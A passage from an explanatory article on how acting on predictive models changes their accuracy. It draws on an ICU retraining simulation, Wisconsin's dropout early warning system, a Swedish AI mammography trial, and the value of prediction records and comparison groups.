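A simulation suggests that these effects could be large. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in two health systems. They simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions and then retrained the model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one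 retraining.

Models also interfered with one another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model for predicting kidney injury was already in use. When both types of model were introduced together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. By acting on one model's predictions, a hospital could therefore spoil the data for another model it had never used. The study used real admissions but simulated the doctors' responses, so the percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

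Routine retraining is safe when nobody acts on the predictions. Liley and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. Surgeons can use it to tell patients what to expect without using it to decide who has an operation.

Otherwise, one option is to model the doctors' responses as well, which requires records of what they did or of how patients changed during the year. Another is to keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. In the drug example, doctors would first act on the original warning, and the second score would then estimate the remaining risk, so each score would keep its original meaning. In a simplified model, Liley and colleagues show that this can gradually bring everybody to about the same level of risk. That could cost far more than the hospital can afford, and equalizing risk may not be the best use of the money.

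### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Researchers have measured the effect of a real warning system in schools over almost a decade. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

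*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

If the warnings worked perfectly, those gaps would shrink, because a high-risk label is supposed to bring help that prevents the pupil from dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues describe such a label as a prediction that ought to negate itself. The gaps therefore show that the system could identify pupils who needed help, but not whether labelling them helped.

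To measure that, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of a cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. The system added about 3 percentage points to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 78.5%, so the label changed at a prediction of about 75.5%. A similar cutoff separated moderate from low risk. The researchers compared pupils within one point of each cutoff, in districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year.

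| Label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of moderate risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate instead of low risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An increase of almost 5 points would be valuable because it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the labels may also have had no effect, or a slightly harmful one. A second test, using the method of predicting from predictions, could not rule out zero effect either.

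The comparison also measures the effect of a label, which may differ from the effect of the whole system. If counsellors looked at the underlying scores and ignored the labels, pupils on both sides of a cutoff would get the same help, and the study would miss any benefit. The study could also overstate the benefit if a counsellor took time from a pupil just above the cutoff to help one below it, because the gap between them would grow even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

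Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere had been disappointing. One covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools that got a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial followed pupils long enough to show whether the systems affected graduation.

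The Wisconsin scores were also too pessimistic, especially for White pupils, which the overall AUC did not show. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for others. Warnings that helped pupils graduate would make the scores look too pessimistic, but these errors are much larger than the estimated effects of the labels. The difference between the groups also matters for fairness, because a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach White pupils before others who were equally likely to drop out.

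Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. For each model, they looked at the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk. On average, 61% of the first group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the second.

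The first model was more accurate, but its extra accuracy might not have led to more graduates. Suppose some form of help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Giving it to 7,000 struggling pupils would produce about 350 more graduates, whichever model was used to choose them. Targeting schools also makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

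This argument assumes that help works about equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. It also depends on segregation in Wisconsin, where five of the more than 500 high schools account for 10% of dropouts. A system based only on schools would miss struggling pupils in good schools, though those schools may have more time to help them.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model that guides decisions by giving its predictions to randomly chosen doctors, as Cooper and colleagues suggested for the pneumonia models. If the cancer centre had done this, it would have seen 40% survival with the model and 50% without. If patients were randomised individually, the centre would need about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Randomising doctors or whole clinics would require more patients.

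Comparing outcomes before and after deployment takes fewer resources, but other changes in care can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that US and European medical regulators have called for monitoring after deployment in their guidance, but mostly of predictive performance. Monitoring predictive performance would not have protected the patients with fast-growing tumours.

One Swedish trial tested the use of a model by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their breast X-rays (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them look for cancer.

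The AI's assessment of whether a woman has a tumour on the day of her scan is non-performative, because the answer is already settled. Researchers can test it on old scans if they know which women had cancer. But old scans cannot show what radiologists will do with the AI's help. Radiologists may find a tumour they would have missed, or look less carefully at a scan the AI has rated as safe. A woman's later health is also not settled on the day of her scan, because it depends on whether and when she is treated.

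The main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a woman's screening and the date her next one was due, or within two years of her last one. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without.

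| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. AI met this criterion because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, but the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The result is still useful to a health service because AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

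The gain in sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of about 11.

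Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous tumours that would otherwise have appeared years later. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those does no good. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but learning whether AI-supported screening saves lives would take longer follow-up.

### Records and a comparison group

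A trial tests one version of a model under the conditions of the time. To check the model later, an organisation needs records of each prediction, who saw it and what they did. This information is easily lost. In Wisconsin, a software change erased the log-in data from before 2018, so for the system's first years nobody could tell which districts had looked at their scores, and therefore where the predictions could have helped pupils.

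The organisation also needs some people whose care the model does not affect, so it can check whether the model still helps. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random group of patients without scores in each period. The hospital can then retrain the model on their records without the model learning the effects of its own predictions.

This can do serious harm. If the clinic with the heart medicine left out a random 10% of its 2,000 patients, about 100 high-risk people would go without the medicine, and 30 of them would have heart attacks instead of 12. The clinic would get only a rough estimate of their untreated risk, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 39%. If earlier trials had already shown that the medicine works, withholding it for this purpose would be very hard to defend.

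The case for a comparison group is stronger when nobody knows whether the model helps, as with Wisconsin's dropout labels, or when there is not enough help for everyone. It may be enough to withhold only the score, so that doctors still prescribe the medicine to anyone they think needs it. When an organisation cannot introduce a model everywhere at once, it can randomise the order, as in the Ontario heart failure trial.
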